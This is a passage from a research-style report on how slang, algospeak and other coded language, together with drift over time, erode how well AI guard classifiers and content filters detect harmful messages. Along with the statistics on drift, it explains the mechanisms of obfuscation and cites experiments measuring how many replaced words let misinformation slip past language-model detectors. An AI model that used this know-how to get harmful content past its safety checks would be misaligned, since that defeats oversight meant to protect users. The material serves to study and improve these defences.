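# Keeping AI Safety Behavior Reliable as Slang and Coded Language Change

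## What coded language is and why time matters to AI safety systems

Coded language is wording that hides a sensitive meaning from some people or software while others still understand it. For example, many people online write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "die" because they expect a platform's software to hide or remove posts that contain the plainer words. Companies that run AI systems rely on similar software to recognize dangerous requests and people in distress. That software is trained on text gathered up to a certain date, and people keep changing their words afterwards. As a result, a system that recognized a certain kind of message well when its developers finished it may do worse two years later.

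The word "unalive" is older than its present use. *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024), a post on the language blog Grammarphobia, traces the adjective to an 1812 collection of Scottish songs, where it meant "unmoved", and to a 1905 letter, where it meant something closer to "lifeless". The earliest use of the verb that the blog found is in a 2013 episode of the cable cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool proposes to unalive a villain and explains, "I can't really say the k-word out loud". So the verb began as a joke about censorship, years before people used it to get past a real filter. The linguist Adam Aleksic told the radio program The 21st Show that the joke resurfaced in a 2018 meme about the game Roblox, and that people discussing mental health on TikTok then began using the word seriously. The first TikTok posts Grammarphobia cites date from January 2021, and the American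 Dialect Society made the word its Euphemism of the Year for 2021.

"Unalive" then spread beyond the platforms. By 2024, teachers were telling Aleksic about middle-school essays in which Hamlet unalives himself, and a Seattle museum had put "un-alived himself" on a placard about the singer Kurt Cobain. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) recalls hearing people say the word aloud about a suicide, even though no platform was moderating what they said.

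Suppose a developer had built a filter in 2012 to detect posts about suicide, using hand-labeled examples. The few that contained "unalive" would have been literary, such as Elizabeth Bowen's "unalive wet sky", and the filter would have learned nothing from them about suicide. Given a 2021 post that reads "i just want 2 unalive myself", it would have to rely on the surrounding words. A second filter, built in 2022 on recent posts, would have many examples of the word meaning suicide and would very likely catch that post. But it might also flag the Hamlet essay, or a joke from April 2025, quoted in Merriam-Webster's entry *unalive*, in which someone forgets to buy bread and is nearly unalived by Grandma. The first filter is out of date because it lacks the new meaning, and the second because the new meaning has since spread to people who are in no danger.

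### The kinds of coded language

Algospeak is wording that people alter so that others still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to flag it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) explain it using Herbert Clark's distinction between the addressees of a remark and the bystanders who overhear it. Algospeak is addressed to as many people as possible, and the bystander is an algorithm. Older codes mostly hid meaning from other people. In The Conversation's *What is algospeak?*, Roger Kreuz gives the examples of Polari, a private language of gay men in early twentieth-century Britain, and rhyming slang, which a gang member could use to ask for a phone call in front of the police.

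*Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) points out that platforms publish no list of forbidden words, so people who use algospeak often guess what the software blocks, and they disguise some words it would have allowed. Many have good reasons for wanting to be read. Kreuz mentions survivors of sexual assault and people with thoughts of suicide, who look online for others like them but have their posts removed by moderation software. An AI system that treated a disguised spelling as evidence of bad intent would therefore misjudge many people.

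A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but carries a second meaning for a particular audience. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most listeners take to mean "worldly" but some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". This is harder to notice than a word like "unalive", which looks odd even to someone seeing it for the first time, and the speaker can always claim to have meant the innocent sense. The intended meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom, and about what, so it can't be determined from the word alone.

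A euphemism is an indirect expression that people use in place of a sensitive or stigmatized one, like "passed away" for "died". People usually use euphemisms to be tactful, and everyone may still understand what is meant. *Slangvolution* (Keidar, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) defines slang as informal language that typically belongs to a particular group or social setting. Slang shows who belongs to the group, and most of it isn't meant to hide anything. This report counts euphemisms and slang as coded language only when they conceal a sensitive meaning.

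A neologism is a new expression, whatever its purpose. *From sunblock to softblock* (Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a new pairing of a form with a meaning that at some point enters more general use. This includes new coinages such as "yeet", combinations such as "cryptocurrency", and old words with new senses, such as "transformer". By this definition, the verb "unalive" is a neologism even though the spelling has been in print for two centuries. Software that checks for words missing from a dictionary would find "yeet" but miss the new sense of "transformer".

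The categories overlap considerably. A TikTok user who writes "unalive" to keep a video online is using both algospeak and a euphemism. A pupil writing about Hamlet may use it only as a euphemism, or simply because classmates do. Hughes and colleagues already count "unalive" among the terms that have passed into general youth slang. A dog whistle can also be algospeak if it gets a hateful post past a filter. These labels therefore fit a particular use of a word better than the word itself. The same disguise techniques also appear across categories, and Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort them into eleven classes regardless of the writer's purpose.

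### Where safety behavior resides

When someone types a message to an AI chat service, two separate pieces of software may determine whether the service handles it safely. One is the chat model itself. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, from which it learns what words mean and how people use them. This text ends at a date called the training cutoff. The developers then add safety training, which uses example conversations or ratings of the model's answers to teach it to decline harmful requests and respond carefully to people at risk. The safety training data also has an end date, and a new word could appear in the large body of text but be missing from the safety training data.

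The other is a guard classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI uses both, training its models to respond safely and putting further layers around them to catch unsafe inputs and outputs. A guard can check the user's prompt before the chat model generates anything, the response afterwards, or both, as the recent guard introduced in *GLiGuard* (2026) does. Social media companies use similar classifiers on users' posts. Guards usually choose between two labels, but the one described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a third, "controversial", for responses whose risk depends on the context or the audience. Much coded language would seem to fit this third label.

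A guard learns what counts as harmful from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier never receives the written policy. People use the policy to label texts as safe or unsafe, and the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe texts have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the policy changes, developers have to retrain the classifier. Newer guards can take written rules as input, which helps when the rules change, but they still learn what words mean from training.

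Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, shows how particular those examples can be. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used the opening messages of conversations from a dataset that Anthropic researchers had published in 2022. One of Meta's own models wrote replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and in-house testers labeled each message and each reply. This produced 13,997 pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. Only 89 of the messages fell under suicide and self-harm, so anything the guard learned at this stage about how people bring up that subject came from a few dozen messages written in 2022 or earlier. The test messages came from the same pool, so a good score on them could not show how well the guard would handle the vocabulary of 2024.

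The guard and the chat model are separate pieces of software, so they can go out of date at different times. An operator can replace the guard without changing the chat model behind it, or run a new chat model behind an old guard for a long time.

### Two kinds of drift

The general name for the problem is temporal distribution shift, or drift: a change over time in the texts that a model receives, or in their correct labels, relative to its training data. Let x be a text and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. At any time t there is some probability p_t(x, y) of receiving text x with label y. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, a paper on the moderation of newspaper comments, give the standard definition. Drift has occurred between times t0 and t1 if, for some text x,

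p_t0(x, y) ≠ p_t1(x, y)

The joint probability is the product p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), so if it changes, at least one factor must have changed.

The first factor, p(x), is how often each text turns up. In early 2020, "coronavirus" and "quarantine" went from rare to constant in newspaper comments within weeks. Moderators would still have rejected the same insults as in 2019, but many comments were now about things that hardly appeared in older training data. The second factor, p(y | x), is the probability that a given text counts as harmful. Justen and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose managers raise the threshold for restricting comments, so that an identical comment can have a different correct label than before. The technical literature calls a change in p(y | x) real drift, and a change in p(x) that leaves p(y | x) the same virtual drift.

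Justen and colleagues classify changes in abusive language as changes in p(x). This is right for a new spelling, because a new string is a new x, but it doesn't fit an existing string that acquires a new meaning. Their own examples of semantic change, "wicked" and "sick", are existing words that used to be negative and can now be praise.

A policy is normally about meanings: it covers posts about suicide, say, in whatever words. Write h(m) = 1 if the policy covers the meaning m, and h(m) = 0 if it does not. A text can have several possible meanings, so the probability that it is harmful is a sum over them:

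p_t(y = 1 | x) = Σ_m h(m) · p_t(m | x)

The time subscript applies to the probability that someone who writes x means m, which changes with the language, but not to the policy h, which nobody has changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2010 two out of every hundred people who posted "feeling unalive today" were thinking about death and the others were just tired, and that by 2022 the figure was forty in a hundred. Then p(y = 1 | x) has risen from 0.02 to 0.40, although the text and the policy are the same. A classifier that is no longer being trained gives the post the same score in both years, so a score that was right in 2010 is wrong in 2022. If tired people later start using the phrase as a joke again, the probability falls and a filter from 2022 scores the post too high.

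In practice the two kinds of drift occur together, because a word that gains a meaning usually becomes more common too. The line between them also depends on what the developers count as the input, x. If the classifier receives the whole conversation instead of a single post, two uses of "feeling unalive today" may have different context around them, which makes them different inputs and removes some of the ambiguity.

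When only p(x) has changed, the old labels are still correct and the classifier just needs examples of the new inputs. But if p(y | x) has changed, some of the old examples are now mislabeled, and adding new data without correcting them trains the classifier on contradictory labels.

### Measuring a filter

Research on filters often uses four terms. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A false positive is a harmless item flagged as harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either one is low.

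In the invented counts below, a filter processes 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. The second column shows the counts after ten of the people whose messages the filter used to catch switch to a word it doesn't recognize.

| | Before the new word | After the new word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 20 | 20 |
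| Harmless, passed | 930 | 930 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| Precision | 40/60 = 67% | 30/50 = 60% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Accuracy, the share of all messages the filter labels correctly, falls only from 97 to 96 percent, because most messages are harmless and the filter still passes nearly all of them. An operator who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change.

A filter can also make the opposite error and flag harmless messages. If the filter in the first column already associates "unalive" with suicide, and forty people whose harmless messages used to pass start using the word in jokes, false positives rise from 20 to 60. Recall stays at 80 percent, but precision drops to 40 percent.

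F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose the filter in the first column has the same recall and the same rate of mistakes on harmless messages, but the 50 harmful messages arrive among 10,000 messages instead of 1,000. False positives rise to about 209, precision falls to 16 percent and F1 falls to 0.27, though neither the language nor the filter has changed. A fall in F1 between two years is therefore weak evidence that the language has drifted, unless the share of harmful messages was about the same in both test sets.

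## How coded expressions hide meaning and why they are replaced

People can read some disguised words at first sight but have to learn others from someone who already knows them. Someone who has never seen "bl00d" will still read it as "blood", but they couldn't guess from the word "accountant" that some people on TikTok use it to mean a sex worker. Software with a training cutoff likewise has some chance of reading a spelling that is new to it, but much less chance of knowing a meaning that people agreed on after its training data ended.

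### What a reader needs to recover the meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues defined their eleven classes by how a reader recovers the meaning, so a plea for help and a drug advertisement can fall into the same class. Two annotators labeled 2,000 posts: 1,400 TikTok captions from spring 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding months. They found 1,737 coded expressions in 44.8 percent of the posts. Coded language is probably rarer than that on both platforms, because the researchers selected some of the posts for containing likely terms.

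The table groups the classes by what a reader needs. The paper doesn't group them, and some could fit in more than one group. The watermelon example comes from Hughes and colleagues, and the other examples come from Firoozfar and colleagues.

| What the reader needs | Class | Example | Posts containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word's form or sound | Orthographic transformation | "w33d" for "weed" | 151 |
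| | Phonetic substitution | "not see" for "Nazi" | 331 |
| | Morpho-lexical encoding | "covidiot", from "COVID" and "idiot" | 56 |
| A rule or another language | Formal encoding systems | "ex-say", Pig Latin for "sex" | 63 |
| | Cross-linguistic transformation | "muerte", Spanish for "death" | 10 |
| A learned convention | Formal compression | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 240 |
| | Conventional sign reassignment | "9" for "a parent is watching" | 128 |
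| | Referential alias encoding | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 |
| | Pictorial and symbolic encoding | a watermelon emoji for the Palestinian cause | 72 |
| Context | Semantic circumlocution | "that kind of content" for pornography | 135 |
| | Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | "snow" for cocaine | 45 |

Readers can work out codes based on form or sound from the text itself. The numerals in "w33d" look like letters, and "not see" sounds like "Nazi" when said aloud. Codes based on sound were the most common in the sample. Hughes and colleagues could not name a typical example of them, because writers can draw on the whole sound system of their language. They add that TikTok's text-to-speech and automatic captions influence which codes people choose there.

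Pig Latin encodes a word by moving its opening consonants to the end and adding "ay". The result doesn't need to resemble the original, because a person or program that knows the rule can decode even words they have never seen in Pig Latin. Words hidden by translation into another language can be decoded in much the same way with a dictionary.

Readers can't guess the meaning of a convention this way, since nothing in the digit 9 suggests a parent looking over someone's shoulder. According to Hughes and colleagues, Palestinians have used the watermelon as a symbol of protest since 1967, when Israel banned the display of their flag, and they began using the emoji soon after it reached keyboards in 2015. A reader who doesn't know this history sees only a piece of fruit. Initialisms such as "DV" are a little easier to guess because they give the first letters of the words, but many other phrases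 share those letters.

The phrase "that kind of content" uses only ordinary words and has no fixed coded meaning to look up. Readers work out what it refers to from the rest of the conversation, so software that inspects words one at a time can't detect that meaning.

The classes are not sharply separated. Hughes and colleagues classify "unalive" as word formation because it uses the prefix "un-" in a new way, while *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) classifies it as paraphrase. Fillies and Paschke's scheme has only seven classes: respelling into a non-word, respelling into a different real word, abbreviation, emoji, paraphrase, a new use for an existing word, and resemblance in sound.

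Writers also combine mechanisms. Firoozfar and colleagues found more than one mechanism in 257 of their 1,737 expressions, or 14.8 percent. To understand "161", for instance, a reader must replace each digit with the letter at that position in the alphabet, which gives AFA, and then know that AFA stands for Anti-Fascist Action. The researchers infer that new codes can be new combinations of old mechanisms, which is one reason they also tried the taxonomy as a prompt for language models.

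If so, a model could be years out of date and still decode many new expressions, as long as it can carry out the operations. Conventions are harder because the model needs to have seen the particular word in use. Fillies and Paschke thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might know the abbreviations, emoji and repurposed words in their test from media coverage in 2022, and might therefore do worse on more recent ones. Respellings seemed to them to depend more on a general grasp of language.

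### Why people replace a code

People invent coded expressions to mention subjects that they believe a filter or an authority is monitoring. According to research summarized by Hughes and colleagues, most of the inventors on TikTok belong to marginalized groups, such as queer, disabled and Black creators. Other people then copy these expressions. They must spread to be useful to someone with an audience, but each new user makes them easier for outsiders to notice.

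The outsider may be a moderator, a journalist, a police officer or a company that trains classifiers. When such a company recognizes a new coded word, it adds posts containing the word to its training data with the correct labels. Daniel Klug co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, he says that if people spell "boobs" with zeros, TikTok will soon notice, and they will move to new codes, images or even gestures.

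Publicity can make a code useless even if no filter changes. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022, people began to use "camping" online as code for helping someone travel to another state for an abortion. The word soon drew press coverage, and Kari Nixon of Whitworth University told NBC News that "a code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is" (quoted by Hughes and colleagues).

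People then substitute a new expression, and the process starts again. Chinese internet users who criticize President Xi Jinping have done this many times. They compared him to Winnie the Pooh until the authorities banned such references, and some have used a phrase meaning "narrow-necked bottle", which sounds like his name in Mandarin. Hughes and colleagues find a similar "lexical arms race" in the drug trade, where companies borrow dealers' private vocabulary for consumer products and the dealers have to invent new terms.

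Real cases are less orderly than this sequence. Users can't see when a filter has started detecting a word, so they may abandon a code that still works or keep using one that doesn't. This makes the disappearance of a word poor evidence that a filter caught it. People also keep using some words, such as "unalive", after they stop working as codes. Developers therefore can't replace old words in a filter with new ones, because the filter would miss everyone who still uses the old ones.

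The filter is one cause of this kind of drift. Retraining it to catch a respelling gives people a reason to stop using that respelling, so the improvement developers measured on last month's posts may not last. By contrast, the surge of "coronavirus" comments in 2020 would have come whatever the moderators did.

It is unclear how long a code lasts. Hughes and colleagues work from collected examples and don't measure how long the cycle takes, and Klug says only that it "won't take long" for TikTok to recognize a spelling.

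### The euphemism treadmill

Polite words also get replaced, but for a different reason. Stollznow (2020), in *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill*, gives the example of "latrine", which gave way to "water closet", then "toilet", then "bathroom", then "restroom". People adopted each new word because it sounded cleaner than the last, but it became associated with the same place and eventually seemed just as indelicate. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this the euphemism treadmill.

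Stollznow's main example is the series of terms for intellectual disability. Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" to classify intelligence, and all three became insults. In the mid-twentieth century "mentally retarded" replaced them, and people turned that into an insult almost at once. "Special" followed and soon acquired negative connotations too. Stollznow says that changing the label doesn't necessarily improve how people feel about the thing it names. In a passage that appears in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, the linguist John McWhorter similarly says that people can change their words faster than their opinions, so each new word comes to carry the old opinions.

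A euphemism on the treadmill fails because people connect it too closely with an unpleasant subject. This happens without any filter, and without concealment, since everyone who asked for the restroom expected the listener to know what it was for. A code, by contrast, fails when the wrong people or programs understand it. If platforms stopped moderating, people would have less reason to invent respellings, but they would go on replacing polite words.

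The treadmill causes real drift for classifiers because it turns neutral words into hostile ones. "He is a moron" could have been a doctor's assessment a century ago and is now an insult, and training on a mixture of old and new text will expose a model to both uses. However, the replacement terms are often introduced publicly. A developer can read about a new diagnostic term when doctors adopt it, but can seldom read about a code that teenagers made up last week.

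Some euphemisms stay acceptable instead of being replaced. *Searching for PETs* (2022), a paper on detecting euphemisms automatically, cites earlier research that found people use some euphemisms so often that they become commonly accepted terms, such as "venereal disease". Stollznow notes that "special" remains acceptable in "Special Olympics", as does "handicapped" in some contexts when it refers to parking spaces. So a developer can't assume that a polite word will become unacceptable after a predictable time, or in every context at once.

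Both processes can affect the same word. If "unalive" comes to sound as harsh as the words it replaced, tactful speakers will look for another word, even on platforms that never blocked "unalive".

### When the harmless meaning survives

"Moron" has lost its medical meaning, so a filter can treat nearly every modern use as an insult. "Snowflake" is harder to handle because it is both an insult for someone who takes offense easily and the normal word for a crystal of snow. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) call this polysemy retention, where a word gains a hostile meaning while keeping its ordinary one. Their project, whose name stands for "A Hate Lexicon Through Time", aimed to list English words with both kinds of meaning and give evidence of their use in different periods.

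They worked with two archives. The older one holds about 50 million articles from American newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964. The modern one combines about 50 million extremist forum posts from 2001 to 2024 with nearly 3 million items from six datasets that other researchers had labeled for hate or toxicity. To choose candidate words, they merged nine existing lists of abusive language and narrowed the result in stages.

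| Step | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Keep singular words of at least four letters with a detailed entry in the online dictionary Wiktionary | 6,696 |
| Keep words with a neutral and a derogatory sense, no more than 30 definitions, at least four uses in each archive and at most 100,000 in total | 2,503 |
| Keep words that a small language model judged, from the definitions alone, to have both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning | 522 |
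| Keep words that two larger models judged hateful in one period but not in the other | 23 |
| Remove unsuitable words by hand | 19 |

Franzese and colleagues gave the small model each word's definitions but not the word itself, because language models learn mostly from recent text and tend to treat a word people find offensive today as if it had always been offensive. When they also supplied example quotations, the model kept 2,427 of the 2,503 words, so the researchers dropped the quotations.

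Next, the researchers had two of Google's Gemini models judge the 522 words as a linguist of the early twentieth century, and separately as a modern one. A word became a candidate if one persona called it hateful and the other didn't. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20 percent of their selected words, and runs of different models about 5 percent. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times and pooled its answers, which gave 48 words from one model and 36 from the other. They kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools, then read samples of real usage and removed "simp", "yahoo", "troll" and "stan".

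The count of 19 is therefore a poor estimate of how many English words behave this way. Other starting lists, or another ten runs, could have produced a different set. As a check, the researchers tracked five words they already knew to be good examples, and all five survived to the end. But the check was weak for at least one of them, "snowflake", because the instructions to the early twentieth-century persona had named it as a word to treat as inoffensive.

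These words are a problem for a word list no matter how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts contain "snowflake" and 300 of them use it as an insult. If the word is on the list, the filter flags all 1,000 posts, and its precision on them is 30 percent. If the word is off the list, the filter misses all 300 insults. No setting in between is possible, because a list treats every post containing the word the same way. "Seggs", a common respelling of "sex", doesn't cause this problem because it has no other meaning, so a platform that wants to find posts about sex can add it to the list.

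A classifier that processes the whole post can do better than a word list because nearby words, such as "windshield" or "liberal", help distinguish the meanings of "snowflake". It still needs training examples of both meanings. If nearly all the training posts containing "snowflake" came from political arguments, the classifier could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hostility and wrongly flag some posts about snow, though fewer than a word list would.

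Counting the word also doesn't show which meaning people intend. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspaper archive and 1,923 times in the modern one, but those figures include both the weather term and the insult, and they come from very different kinds of text. We can conclude little more from them than that people used the word in both periods.

All 19 words shifted from neutral to hostile. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources: old newspapers rarely printed slurs, so the archive was unlikely to show slurs that later became harmless or were reclaimed by their targets. Some of the 19, such as "swine" and "scab", are plain insults, so polysemy retention also occurs outside coded language. But codes like "accountant" and "camping" depend on it. The more often people use such a word innocently, the more innocent posts a platform would flag by blocking it, which probably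 protects the code even after the platform learns what it means.

### The trade-off between hiding and being understood

Someone who writes complete nonsense will get past any filter, but nobody will understand it. Fillies and colleagues turned this limit into a model. Let d be the amount of alteration in a text, for instance the number of words that the writer has replaced. Let U(d) be the share of readers who still recover the meaning. They propose that U follows a logistic curve, which stays high at first, drops, and then levels off near zero:

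U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

The number α sets how steep the drop is, and β sets where it happens. When d equals β, the exponent is zero and U is one half. The researchers call this 50 percent threshold the point of Majority Understandable Modulation. Beyond it, most readers no longer understand the algospeak, and it has become a private code.

The probability that a filter flags the text, D(d), falls along a curve of the same shape with its own steepness and midpoint. A writer who wants to reach people without being flagged wants to maximize U(d) × (1 − D(d)). This product is small with no alteration, because the filter flags the text, and with very heavy alteration, because nobody can read it. It becomes large in between only if some level of alteration gets the text past the filter while people can still understand it.

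The midpoint β depends on the audience. People who share jokes and references can follow more heavily altered expressions than strangers can. Midpoints also change during the replacement cycle. As a code spreads, more readers learn it and their midpoint rises. When developers retrain a filter on the code, the filter's midpoint rises too, and once it catches up with the readers' midpoint, the code no longer serves its purpose.

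To test the two curves, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each making a false claim about COVID-19. One says that a mask kills its wearer by starving the brain of oxygen. They checked that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled every sentence as misinformation, and had it pick the six words that mattered most to that label. A researcher then replaced these words, starting with the most important, at five levels from roughly 10 to 50 percent of the sentence. They repeated this with each of the seven strategies from Fillies and Paschke's scheme, which gave 700 items (20 sentences × 5 levels × 7 strategies).

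Seven language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed two tasks on these items. In the detection task, each model judged three times whether the statement contained misinformation, and the majority answer counted. In the reconstruction task, each model tried to restore the words that the researcher had replaced, and it succeeded if the result was at least 95 percent similar to the original.

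As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven strategies, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. Simple respelling did little to prevent detection. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80 percent of the statements at the highest level of alteration. The researchers attribute this to how familiar substitutions such as "3" for "e" have become.

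Existing words in a new role, which the paper calls code words, had a much larger effect. For GPT-4o-mini the fitted detection curve has a steepness of 1.48 and a midpoint of 2.71, so after about 2.7 replacements the model missed half of the statements. Putting whole numbers into the formula gives the share of statements flagged:

- D(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.48 × (1 − 2.71))) ≈ 93 percent
- D(2) ≈ 74 percent
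- D(3) ≈ 39 percent

An appendix to the paper lists the midpoint as 3.70 instead, without explaining the difference.

Reconstruction fell much sooner, dropping to one half at its midpoint of 0.85 code words. With a single code word in the sentence, GPT-4o-mini restored the original in only 40 percent of cases, yet by the fitted curve it flagged about 93 percent of the same statements. It therefore flagged at least about half of all the statements without being able to restore the missing word. The other six models had the same gap, with reconstruction midpoints for code words between 0.5 and 1.2 and detection midpoints between 1.7 and 2.7.

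So a model can often judge a sentence without decoding every word in it. If someone replaces "oxygen" with "biscuits" in the sentence about masks, the rest still means that a mask deprives the brain of something and that the wearer dies, and a model can recognize this as false without decoding "biscuits". A guard classifier might therefore handle a term coined after its training cutoff if the rest of the message conveys enough of the meaning. A message like "feeling unalive today" provides far less context.

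However, Fillies and colleagues suggest that models may flag "anomalous patterns" without recovering the meaning, and their experiment can't rule this out. All 20 sentences were false, and the researchers didn't disguise any true statements in the same way, so the results can't show how often the models would have flagged those too. A model that flagged any odd sentence about masks would have scored well on this test, but it would be a nuisance in practice because it would also flag true statements.

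The reconstruction task may also understate how well the models understand the text. GPT-4o-mini's midpoint for paraphrases was 0.76, lower than for code words, but a reader can understand a paraphrase and still fail to guess the exact word it replaced. For example, a reader might restore "passed away" to "died" when the original was "perished", and a strict word comparison could count that as a failure.

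The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of human participants. Language models stood in for both the readers and the filter. If real readers resembled GPT-4o-mini, code words would be a poor kind of algospeak, because readers would stop understanding the message well before the filter stopped detecting it. Yet people use code words successfully, probably because an account's followers have learned its codes, whereas the models had no chance to learn them beforehand. An experiment with human readers, some of whom already knew the codes, would show how far apart the two curves are.

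The material is also limited to 20 English sentences on one subject, and the results may differ for hate speech or messages from people in distress. The replacements targeted the words that GPT-4o relied on most. Ordinary users can only guess which words those are, so they would probably need more replacements to get the same effect.

The experiment also tested each model at only one point in time. If "biscuits" caught on as a word for oxygen, readers would learn it from one another and filters would learn it from new training data, but without a later test, the experiment can't show which would learn it first.

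## How much detection declines over time, and what causes it

Developers usually test a classifier with a random split, which means they shuffle a set of labeled messages, train the classifier on most of them and score it on the rest. This gives a fair estimate of future performance only if future messages resemble the collected ones, so it hides drift. Suppose a developer shuffles posts from 2019 to 2023 and holds back a fifth for testing. About four fifths of the posts containing "unalive" will be in the training set, so the classifier will have learned the word before the test. Once in use, it will receive posts from 2024 without having trained on any.

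A chronological split avoids this. The developer trains on posts up to some date, say the end of 2021, and tests on later ones. The classifier then has to handle words and events that appeared after that date, as it would in practice. Most published evaluations of safety classifiers still use test data that resembles the training data, according to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025).

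### What a random split hides

Justen and colleagues measured the difference with 256,173 reader comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 16,850. They trained two classifiers on equally large sets of comments and tested both on the same comments from the last eight months. One training set contained only comments from before those eight months, while the other covered all twenty months, as a random split would, but excluded the test comments.

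The first classifier had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632, so a random split would have overstated performance on future comments by about four points. The monthly gap between them grew from 0.038 in November 2019 to 0.099 in June 2020. These gaps may be underestimates, because only a third of the second classifier's training set came from the test period.

The pandemic caused a sudden drop in the F1 of the classifier with older training data, from 0.593 in February 2020 to 0.525 in March, while the other classifier's F1 hardly changed. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in comments from January and February and 3,019 times in comments from March and April. The classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs as input, so a word missing from that list had no effect on the score. A modern language model can at least use the rest of the sentence, so the same shock might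 harm it less.

The drop in F1 from 0.655 to 0.473 also exaggerates the decline. In June 2020 the classifier trained on older data had a precision of 0.604, a recall of 0.605 and an F1 of 0.473. For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it has to lie between them. The published figures must therefore be averages over the rejected and accepted comments. Averaged recall fell only from 0.661 to 0.605 over the eight months. If these are simple averages, random guessing would give a recall of 0.5, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

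In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the data into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 in F1 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones. They suggest that old news stories continue and their vocabulary stays in use, so a classifier trained on comments from 2020 also learns words from 2019.

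Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same asymmetry in general web text. They trained a small language model from scratch on each year of three large text collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

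This loss in performance grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and it was larger when the training year came first, as it always does for a deployed classifier.

### When harmful posts become rarer

Later papers often cite *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) as evidence of rapid decline. Franzese and colleagues were still citing it for "sharp performance drops" over time in November 2026. Florio and colleagues, who worked on a website that monitored hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter, trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017. One was AlBERTo, an Italian version of Google's language model BERT, and the other was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that separates two classes of text with a mathematical boundary. They tested both on a sample of about 2,000 tweets from each month from September 2018 to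 February 2019.

Over those six months, AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330, and the SVM's fell from 0.540 to 0.256. However, the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5 percent to 8.6 percent, and both classifiers found a larger share of them, with recall rising from 0.535 to 0.707 for AlBERTo and from 0.602 to 0.686 for the SVM.

To see how much the changed share matters, let π be the share of harmful items, r the recall, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Then

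F1 = 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 falls when π falls, even if r and f stay the same. To remove that effect, we can combine February's r and f with September's π in the formula. This gives an F1 of about 0.64 for AlBERTo and 0.57 for the SVM, both higher than their actual September scores. The classifiers did get worse in one respect, since AlBERTo's false positive rate rose from about 17 to 24 percent and the SVM's from about 30 to 35 percent. But the losses of 0.227 and 0.284 come from the scarcity of hateful tweets in the later samples. Florio and colleagues name the lower share of hateful tweets as a likely factor in the last two months.

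Their paper contains better evidence that old training data hurts detection. They also trained a fresh version of AlBERTo on the roughly 2,000 tweets from the month just before each test. They tested the old and fresh versions on the same tweets, so a change in the share of hateful tweets can't by itself explain why one did worse. In October, the old version's F1 score, averaged over both classes, was 0.674 and the fresh one's was 0.679. By February, the old version had dropped to 0.587 while the fresh one scored 0.673, although the old one had trained on five times as many tweets.

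An operator who wanted above all to catch hateful tweets would have preferred the old classifier, which found 71 percent of them in February, while the fresh version found only 34 percent. The fresh version scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms. This was probably due in part to its January training tweets, which contained little hate speech.

### A recent decline that mostly disappears

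The share of hateful posts also matters for a more recent result. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and moderation tools on 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset about online attacks in Singapore. The systems ranged from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and included Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. The researchers asked each language model to classify every post as "respectful" or "toxic", without giving it any examples.

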